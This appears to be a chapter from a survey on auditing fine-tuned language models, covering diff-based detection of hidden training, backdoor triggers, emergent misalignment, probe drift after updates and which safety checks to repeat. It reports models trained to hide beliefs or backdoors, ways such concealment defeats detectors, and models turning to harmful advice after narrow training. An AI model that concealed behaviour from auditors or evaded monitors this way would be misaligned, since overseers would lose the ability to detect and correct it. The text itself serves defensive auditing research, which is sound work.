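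The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user is female. It detected side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and occasional broken text, but missed the assumption because the model almost never expressed it on these prompts. The cake model would probably pose the same problem, since few users ask about baking. Kempf and colleagues warn against using such comparisons as the only audit.

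### Diff Mining

Fine-tuning can make a word more likely without making it likely enough to appear in an answer. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such words in ordinary web text. For a context $x$ and a token $v$, they compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score for the token before the softmax. At each of the first 30 positions in each text, they select the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. They then rank every token by how often they selected it.

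For the cake model, "Technique" was among the selected tokens at 20.1% of positions, compared with an expected 0.07% for a token chosen at random from the vocabulary of about 150,000. Other leading tokens included "Professional", "Precision" and "Frozen", which fit documents about professional methods and frozen butter. But the English word "cake" was not in the top 20, so an auditor would still have to question the model to work out the subject.

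Kocher and colleagues studied another model, which had learned false facts about both cakes and code comments. They grouped together tokens whose scores rose in the same contexts. One group contained mostly baking words and another mostly coding words. A third contained fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

A harder test used a 70-billion-weight Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the systems that score answers during RL, and to conceal those beliefs. Some human teams had failed in a similar audit after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining's leading tokens matched at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate. However, Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. An auditor without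 the list would know to ask about chocolate, but not what the model believed about it.

The choice of text also affects the result. Multilingual text brought up color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about probabilities. Diff Mining's main weakness is that it can find only changes that leave a trace on the text it uses, which a developer can remove through training. It also requires both models to use the same tokens.

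### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for new behavior in the weight update itself. They apply SVD to the update, which shows what the changed matrix adds to its output:

$$\Delta W\,a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top a)\,u_i$$

The term $v_i^\top a$ measures how well an incoming activation $a$ matches the input pattern $v_i$, and $u_i$ is the output direction that the matrix then adds. If fine-tuning taught the model a new behavior, one of the leading output directions may become unusually active whenever that behavior occurs.

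Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 leading output directions from each layer's attention output matrix and MLP down-projection matrix, 20 per matrix. They run harmless prompts through the model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. After that, they flag any prompt that produces a similarity outside the recorded range for a direction, and widen that range to include the new value.

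The $n$-th harmless prompt has about a $2/n$ chance of setting a new high or low along a given direction. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 prompts. The measured false-alarm rate in the backdoor tests was below 1%.

In nine setups with hidden triggers, the method flagged 93% to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. In three models that had undergone unlearning, it flagged 36% to 95% of prompts about the targeted topics. Pushing activations along the leading directions partly restored dangerous knowledge in one of these models, so the unlearning had not fully erased it.

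Zhong and Raghunathan also examined commercial and research chat models. The prompts that most strongly activated the leading directions suggested heavy training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They found relevant examples in the public training data of OLMo, one of the models. The method can therefore reveal something about broad fine-tuning, although they checked the data only for behaviors they had already found.

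A monitor of this kind can't flag a behavior that never occurs in the prompts it sees. Zhong and Raghunathan, in *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, also acknowledge that the method assumes singular directions are the right units of analysis and can't separate features that share the same directions. The method also examines only the matrices that write into the running sum. Training only the MLP gate and expanding matrices, one of the ways to limit forgetting described earlier, would leave the matrices it examines unchanged, so it would have nothing to analyze.

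When the fine-tune comes as a LoRA adapter, a more direct option may be to question a language model that takes the adapter's weights as input. *LoRAcles* trains such models on adapters made from small sets of documents, and they answer questions about the weights in plain language. The paper reports the best results so far on AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviors.

### Average activation differences

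Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations on web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they average the difference at the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\right]$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves whatever the fine-tuning added everywhere. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) then interprets this average in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's output head to the average, as if it had come from the last layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope inserts the average into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and records which tokens the model predicts. Steering adds a multiple of the average to the model's activations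 while the model answers ordinary prompts.

For a 1-billion-weight model fine-tuned on cake baking, the top Patchscope token was "Culinary". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cake-baking method instead. An AI agent given these results described the training as technical culinary instruction. A grading model scored this description 3 out of 5, meaning the agent had identified the subject and some of the details.

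Minder and colleagues tested 33 models. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice, and six played a game in which they hid a word. The last had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. The table shows how often an agent got the general subject of the fine-tuning right (a grade of at least 2) and how often it described the fine-tuning in detail (at least 4).

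| Information available to the agent | General subject | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to both models | 39% | 1% |

ADL clearly helped, but most descriptions produced with it still lacked important details. For example, a description of the cake model could mention baking but not the oven temperature.

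### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features that describes the activations of both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. For activations $x_b$ and $x_f$ from the base and fine-tuned models, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(E_b x_b + E_f x_f)\right), \qquad \hat{x}_b = D_b z, \qquad \hat{x}_f = D_f z$$

The matrices $E_b$ and $E_f$ convert activations into feature strengths, TopK keeps only the strongest, and $D_b$ and $D_f$ rebuild the activations from them. Each feature therefore has one vector in each model, $d_i^b$ and $d_i^f$. Comparing their lengths shows whether the feature belongs mainly to the fine-tuned model:

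$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^f\|}{\|d_i^b\| + \|d_i^f\|}$$

An $R_i$ of 0.5 means that the models share the feature equally. If the feature's vector has length 1 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned model, $R_i$ is 0.75.

Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow changes. Training rewards them for rebuilding activations accurately, and a rare, small change contributes little to the total error, so the few active features mostly describe what the models have in common. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a loss that only these features can reduce:

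$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(x_f - x_b) - (D_f - D_b)\,z_\Delta\right\|^2$$

where $z_\Delta$ contains only the strengths of the reserved features. To amplify the differences, they also have each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then run both models on all the answers.

Delta-Crosscoder found features that controlled the new behavior in all ten test models, while earlier crosscoders did so in four to six. On the cake model, the main feature responded to text containing words such as "cake", "temperature", "butter" and "450". Adding the feature's vector to the base model's activations made that model agree that professional bakers recommend 450°F, a claim it normally rejects.

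This is the most specific result for the cake model, but an auditor might not be able to match it. Kassem and colleagues knew which false claim to ask about. By default, they also included the fine-tuning documents in the crosscoder's training data, so "450" may have come directly from those documents. They report that leaving the documents out does not change the results qualitatively.

The method was weakest on the subliminal-learning model, where its main feature had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts and ADL scored higher. On false facts and bad advice, the two methods scored about the same. To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical models and found no feature with $R_i$ far from 0.5. A harmless fine-tune would be a stricter test, because its activations would differ from the base model's.

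### Why narrow fine-tunes are easy to read

Nearly all of these test models learned from data about a single subject. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking words more likely everywhere, whatever the text is about. The average activation difference picks up this constant shift, which resembles the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found hiding old facts.

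Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the shift while the fine-tuned model processed text:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$. If the shift is along the first coordinate, a base activation of $(1, 4)$ and a fine-tuned activation of $(3, 5)$ give $(1, 5)$. Removing the shift made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift was a form of overfitting. The result on ordinary text was unclear for Gemma, where replacing other directions also did damage.

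When the training data also includes ordinary text, a constant shift increases the training loss, because baking words are wrong in most contexts. Adding just 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 about the false facts substantially weakened the trace. With equal amounts, no agent using ADL achieved an average grade above 2. One Llama model lost its readable trace after the smallest addition, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other models mostly kept the false facts, so a weaker trace doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned less.

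Diff Mining did better than ADL at every mixture of cake and ordinary documents that Kocher and colleagues tested. But they tested only versions of one cake model, and even in the most diluted mixture, a third of the documents were about the false cake facts. They also used ADL with the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

Broad chat training left little or no readable trace in ADL, and specialized but more varied training left a partial one. False facts, however, remained readable even when Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original pretrained model, a difference that also includes all the chat training. An auditor can expect these methods to work well on a small, repetitive fine-tune, but a 91% success rate on such models does not predict the success rate on a commercial model trained on many subjects.

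### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a word, phrase or subject in the prompt switches on. The earlier scores don't show which method is best at finding one. Zhong and Raghunathan measured the share of triggered prompts that their monitor flagged. Minder and colleagues graded written descriptions of narrow fine-tunes that had no trigger, so their scores applied to whole models rather than individual prompts. The two groups also used different models.

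Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran the methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They converted every result into ranked lists of tokens and recorded the position of a word that names the hidden behavior. For methods that produce a list at each layer, they combined the lists with

$$\rho(t) = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

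where $r_\ell(t)$ is the rank of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers that they used scores 0.34. One that is first in a single layer and far down in the rest scores little more than 0.016, so the formula favors consistent evidence.

The weight-based method here translates the leading output directions of each update into tokens instead of using them to monitor prompts. The logit lens does this poorly in the middle of a network because it ignores the layers that follow. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last layer. A refined version, the J++-lens, reduces noise in this estimate and improved the weight-based method in all 12 settings.

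The table gives ranks among 72,558 tokens, with the J++-lens applied to both weights and activations. The first number is for an ordinary backdoor, and the second is for a concealed version that the researchers also trained to avoid telltale words on prompts without the trigger.

| Hidden behavior | Weights | Activations | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 2 / 3 | 105 / 25,543 | 2 / 789 |
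| Unrelated topic, triggered by a phrase | 1 / 1 | 2 / 368 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Unrelated topic, triggered by a subject | 4 / 3 | 40 / 2,694 | 1 / 274 |
| Negative view of one person | 20 / 1 | 2,126 / 4,491 | 116 / 31,740 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 / 4 | 3,731 / 1,294 | 895 / 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 / 3 | 23,906 / 15,162 | 16,100 / 4,225 |

The weight-based method put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Diff Mining matched it on three of the ordinary backdoors but failed on all three when the model was trained to conceal them. In most cases, the concealment training targeted the same words used for scoring, so other revealing words may have remained.

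Some of the middling ranks are about what chance would produce. For harmful compliance, the researchers accepted up to 15 words, such as those used in refusals, and counted only the rank of the highest-placed one. In a random ordering, the best of 15 words would rank around 4,500th on average, close to the activation method's 3,731.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The weight-based method ranked refusal words second in the LoRA control, about the same as in the backdoored models. The result showed that training affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. In the fully fine-tuned control, refusal words ranked 44th, so the gap between control and backdoored models was small there too. For the other four behaviors, the target words ranked between 730th and 3,143rd in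 the controls, which makes those detections more convincing.

The weight-based method can also fail. In one backdoored model, reordering and rescaling the hidden units without changing what the model computes moved the target word from 1st to 101st in the method's ranking. In another, training only the matrices that read from the running sum moved it to 261st. Diff Mining still ranked the word first in both models. An auditor should therefore use both a weight-based method and one based on outputs or activations, though combining these forms of concealment could probably defeat both.

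The measurements described earlier would show that something unusual had happened in either case. Reordering the units would produce an update larger than the original matrix and far larger than an ordinary post-training update. Training only the reading matrices would leave the writing matrices exactly unchanged. Neither observation would identify the hidden behavior, and the second could also result from an honest attempt to prevent forgetting.

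To find the trigger itself, Petrowitsch and colleagues searched the vocabulary for tokens that match the input directions to which the reading matrices had become more sensitive. A trigger word ranked first or second for four of six ordinary backdoors. But the triggers ranked about as high in the control models, because their training data also contained them. So an auditor would have to add each candidate to harmless prompts and check whether the model's behavior changes.

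All these results come from one model size and a single training run per backdoor. The triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large commercial fine-tune, they could be a tiny fraction of the data, and the leading directions of the update might then reflect only the legitimate training.

### What a clean result shows

If none of these methods finds anything suspicious, the fine-tune left no change that the auditor could recognize in the texts, layers and directions examined. For the cake model, a clean result would make it less likely that the training data included a large, repetitive set of baking documents, but it would be only weak evidence against one false oven temperature among a million varied examples.

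An auditor can test how small a change a method can detect by planting a known one. For example, they could fine-tune a copy of the base model on 99% ordinary instructions and 1% invented facts. If the method can't find those facts, a clean result for the suspect model is weak evidence against a hidden change of that size. A second copy trained without the invented facts would show which findings are ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

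The planted change should resemble the suspected one, because a method that detects false facts may still miss a conditional behavior. Even a successful test can't rule out deliberate concealment. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that backdoors can be undetectable, and they don't claim their method is a complete detector.

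## Deciding which safety checks to repeat after a modification

A safety evaluation describes the model that the evaluators ran, with its particular weights, number format and prompt template. If any of these changes, the old result becomes a prediction about the new model. The accuracy of that prediction depends on the change and on what the evaluation measured.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

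Chat models learn during post-training to refuse dangerous requests. Later training can weaken that behavior even if the data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average than before.

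Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) recount that result in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* and report a similar experiment on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They removed safety-related questions from the two datasets, trained five copies of each model on each dataset with different random seeds, and tested every copy on 440 unsafe requests. The share of requests that the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case, but it also varied between copies. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. A developer who tested only one copy could mistake a difference of that size for the effect of a safety measure.

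The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained versions. If Fraser and colleagues used those, some of the rise may come from the models learning to follow instructions rather than losing safety training. The rise was far smaller when Llama trained on its own answers to the same questions. This fits the earlier evidence that models forget less when trained this way.

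Newer results come from models that clearly had safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless training suppressed refusals in audio models but preserved their internal detection of harm. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for chat models, that harmless training disrupts an output-side mechanism responsible for refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on just 100 harmless examples severely degraded safety.

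The damage from fine-tuning on harmless data depends on the examples and the settings. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues showed in 2024 that safety degrades when a model trains on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in its representations or gradients. Well-chosen settings can limit the damage. Joshi and colleagues tested older abilities, including safety, and found a small average decline on two of three tasks. The topic of the training data therefore doesn't establish whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and neither does a scan that finds no harmful content.

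If 10% of the results change, the direct test needs only 440 requests to detect a rise of about 4 percentage points in harmful compliance, according to the formula given earlier for retention tests.

### Broad changes after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code made it give harmful answers, including suggestions of violence, to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Such a model can give harmful advice in reply to an ordinary question, so a test that contains only dangerous requests may not detect the problem.

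In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define emergent misalignment more strictly. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behavior, both the prompts and the misaligned content must be outside the training subject, and the change must not be just a loss of ability. A model that gives more bad medical advice after being trained on it doesn't meet this definition, although its developer would still want to know about the change.

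Many studies measure emergent misalignment with about fifty questions or fewer, sometimes under ten. The measured rate also depends on which model judges the answers and where researchers set the cutoff. Domingues and colleagues instead used 3,202 test items for eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviors had changed, so a developer can't tell from one overall score what to fix or test further.

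The misalignment rate also depends on whether refusals are counted in the denominator. If a model gives 100 coherent responses, of which 40 are refusals and 12 are misaligned, the rate is 12% of all responses but 20% of those that attempt an answer. Domingues and colleagues count refusals when refusing is a correct response, as with dangerous requests, and exclude them when the test compares an answer with a known fact.

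For 12 of the datasets, a control model was trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, which is good evidence that the bad answers caused the misalignment in the other models. But for a release decision, the comparison with the starting model matters more, because users are exposed to the new behavior whatever caused it.

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared copies of 12 open models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code, and ran the comparison twice for 11 of the models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure-code training in both runs. Three others showed the effect in only one of their two runs.

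Llama-3.3-70B was among the models with no such effect. But in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the same model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The two studies differed in their questions and training settings as well as their data, but a model that stays aligned after training on one narrow dataset may still become misaligned after training on another.

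Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Once they controlled for response length, most of the apparent recovery that earlier work had found after a little further training disappeared. A developer who repairs a misaligned model this way should therefore repeat the whole behavioral test, with responses of similar length.

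Developers may become able to predict where the damage will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterward. That could help a developer choose questions for a short test, but the developer would still have to ask the modified model those questions.

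### Reusing a probe after an update

Some developers attach a probe to a model to flag harmful requests, and want to keep using it after the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four purposes on small Gemma and Qwen chat models, then applied them unchanged to updated versions. Duan measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random prompt it should flag above a random prompt it shouldn't. AUC ranges from 0.5 for a probe that does no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one.

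Probe AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases after quantization, 43% after LoRA fine-tuning (whether or not the adapter was merged), and 54% after fine-tuning on a 4-bit base. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated safe from unsafe requests in XSTest, a test whose safe prompts contain alarming words.

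The information usually survived. New probes trained on the updated models regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, which requires no labels but does require running the same prompts through both models. The map repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though the standard was lenient: a case counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUC or exceeded 0.70.

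Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found almost no loss when probes trained on four base models were applied to the reasoning and chat models built from them. AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos also tested on XSTest, where Duan's probes were most stable. Tsatsos chose the best layers of each base model, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers.

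In Tsatsos's models, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35° between versions, but the angle did not predict the change in the probe's AUC. A probe measures activations only along its own direction, so a rotation in other dimensions doesn't affect its score.

### AUC and false alarms

A probe in use also needs a threshold, the score at which it flags a prompt. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed through 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, between the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B. No AUC changed by more than 0.0058, and every probe would have met Duan's criteria.

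For example, if the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, the threshold that 1% of them exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises the scores of all prompts, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations does not change their order, so AUC stays the same. But the old threshold is now 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it.

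Between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, though its AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

The developer can detect a moved threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the new model. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false-alarm target, about 10 should trigger an alarm, give or take 3, so a count of 150 would clearly show that the threshold has moved. In all nine cases Shire and Kim tested, choosing a new threshold from the same prompts brought false alarms back to the target, but it did not always restore detection. For the Mistral-7B base and instruct pair, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The developer also needs labeled harmful prompts to measure detection.

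Mapping activations back to the old model does not remove the need for a new threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, and both preserved AUC. But the false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case with one kind and in about half the cases with the other.

If the developer used the probe as a training signal, its scores are even less reliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behavior continues.

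### Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is expensive, so researchers have also tested whether one trained on a base model works on its chat version. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced a middle layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

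$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. In Mistral-7B's chat version, the base SAE scored $(10.37 - 1.80)/(10.37 - 1.70)$, or 98.85%. An SAE trained on the chat model itself scored 99.01%.

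This measure makes reconstructions look better than they are, because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction compares well. The base SAE explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69.2% for the chat SAE. Both figures exclude the roughly 0.2% of tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker that begins a text. With those tokens included, the base SAE's figure fell to 32.2%. Training it on 5 million more tokens raised this to 65.4%, compared with the 800 million tokens used to train an SAE from scratch.

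Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failed to transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differ unusually much. A follow-up, *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer*, concludes that the result depends on the model and the fine-tuning process. It can also depend on the layer. In the diffusion language model that *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested, base SAEs transferred to the instruction-tuned version at every layer except the deepest.

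An SAE can reconstruct a new model's activations well even if its old labels no longer describe what the features do. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on six pairs of base and chat models and found that the unexplained variance rose by only 7 to 8 percentage points. But in Gemma-2-2B, only five of the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the base model were also among the top 64 in the chat model.

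The chat model's features controlled its refusals, while the base model's features had much less effect on them. An auditor who kept monitoring the base model's features would mostly be monitoring the wrong ones. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since only the chat model received its chat template.

Steering vectors, which change behavior when added to activations, often carry over from one version of a model to another. According to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors that improved mathematics in one version of a Qwen or Llama model usually gave some improvement in related models. In the study of Llama-3.3-70B and financial data, an honesty vector from the original model raised the misaligned model's honesty score from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%. The same vector reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so more than a fifth of answers were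 still misaligned.

The study concludes that the training did not rotate the honesty direction, but the result doesn't establish that. A vector at 30° to the new direction would still have 87% of its length along it.

### Why a small weight change is no exemption

A small change in the weights does not justify skipping tests, because there is no known size below which an update is safe. Sandha and colleagues' tiny coding update still improved the model. Update size did not distinguish Joshi and colleagues' catastrophic runs from the others. Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

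Direction matters as much for activations. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on Alpaca for 25 steps, which moved its average activation on harmless prompts by 28.9 standard deviations at one middle layer. The probe's false alarm rate rose to at most 1.6 times its target at any layer. Fine-tuning for 100 steps on a safety dataset moved the activations less, by 22.3 standard deviations, but raised the false alarm rate to 10.5 times its target at the worst layer. More of the second shift was along the direction the probe measures.

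That suggests measuring the change along directions known to be dangerous, but it is hard to know which directions to watch. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no real effect. Removing the original set from the weight gradients changed nothing, so a monitor that watched only those directions in the weight update might have missed the problem. Rao and colleagues likewise found that previously reported signatures in LoRA weights did not consistently track misaligned behavior.

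### Measurements that can trigger a re-test

After any change to the weights that users run, the developer should run a short behavioral test covering refusals, ordinary questions outside the training subject, and every ability that must not weaken. A clear decline in any of these is a reason to repeat the full evaluation. If the new training makes the model more capable, the developer should also repeat any test in which the earlier model did not show a dangerous ability.

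A large weight update, an unusually high KL divergence or a sharp drop in CKA justifies going straight to the full evaluation. Small changes in these measures don't justify skipping checks. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for example, CKA never fell below 0.993 at any layer, yet a probe's false alarms more than doubled. Probes therefore need the check with stored harmless prompts after every update, whatever their AUC.

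Old results carry over without new tests only if the weights, number format, prompt template, sampling settings and surrounding software are all the same.

### Legal triggers

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must meet the Act's duties for that model. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), this can happen when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

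The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, stating that modifiers become providers only above the one-third threshold. If the original compute is unknown and the modifier can't estimate it, the threshold is instead one-third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and one-third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Few fine-tunes come close to this threshold. Pretraining for Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need about 2 trillion to reach it at the same compute per token. A hospital that trains on 10,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each uses 10 million. The threshold determines who has legal duties, but it is useless for deciding when to repeat safety checks, because fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety.

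Anyone whose modification exceeds the threshold has duties only for that modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The threshold does not apply to the original provider, whose later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach to medical devices that contain AI, allowing the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan. The current FDA guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's summary, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assesses their impact. The maker can then make the approved changes without separate authorization for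 each significant one, as the law firm Foley explains in *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

The FDA's approach suits fine-tuning better than a compute threshold does, because the developer has to choose the tests before seeing the results. A hospital could write a plan listing the tests for its letter-writing model in advance, even if no regulator required one. An AI company's safety framework may require new tests after further training, but it doesn't bind outsiders who modify the company's open model.

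### Checks to repeat for each type of modification

| Modification | Checks to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt or chat template, same weights | Refusals and ordinary questions in the new format, and false alarms from probes | Behavior and probe scores can depend on the format |
| Quantization | Short behavioral test, and a spot check of probes | Duan found few large drops in AUC, but rounding can remove part of an earlier fine-tune |
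| Pruning (deleting weights) | Full behavioral test, and SAE reconstruction error | In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), one method at 50% roughly doubled an SAE's error and another raised it sevenfold |
| Merging an adapter that has already passed its tests | Short behavioral test on the merged and rounded file | Merging barely affects probes, but rounding can change the update |
| SFT on harmless data, with or without LoRA | Refusals, ordinary questions and critical abilities, with at least two training seeds, then probe AUC and thresholds | Safety can weaken even if the data contains nothing harmful |
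| RL, or SFT on the model's own answers | The same tests | Forgetting is usually milder, but not always |
| Narrow data that contains bad advice or insecure code, or that nobody has checked | Several separate behaviors outside the training subject, compared with the starting model | Emergent misalignment varies by model, dataset and seed |
| Added safety training | Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and probe thresholds | Safety data moved thresholds far more than general data in Shire and Kim's runs |
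| Training against a probe | Behavioral tests, and a newly trained probe | The old probe's score can improve while the behavior continues |
| Unlearning | Prompting and relearning tests | The knowledge may only be suppressed |
| New release, or long further pretraining | Full evaluation, including dangerous abilities, with new labels for SAE features and a check of the EU compute threshold | Too much may have changed for any old result to be a safe guide |

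## Checking which model is being served and what it was built from

People need to know that a model has changed to know that they should repeat a safety check. Those who use a model through an online interface (API) see only its answers, and the provider can replace the model without changing its name. Kaplan describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. When people download a model's weights instead, the publisher's account of where the weights came from may be wrong.

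### Changed answers and lost abilities

In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June versions and found that the share of GPT-4's programs that passed their tests as written fell from 52% to 10%. The drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, which the testing site could not run. With those marks removed, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones, so the programming had improved.

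The mathematics result was also misleading, because the original test asked whether numbers were prime but included only primes. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers. The March model called almost every number prime, and the June model called almost every number composite, so the drop in accuracy reflected a change in what the model guessed.

Chen and colleagues then added their own composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. This is compatible with the critique's result, because the critique excluded composites with a factor below 30, about 95% of the composites in that range, and the March model could apparently identify these easier ones. The June model also didn't follow the request to reason step by step and answered in about four characters, but this doesn't show that it had lost the ability to reason.

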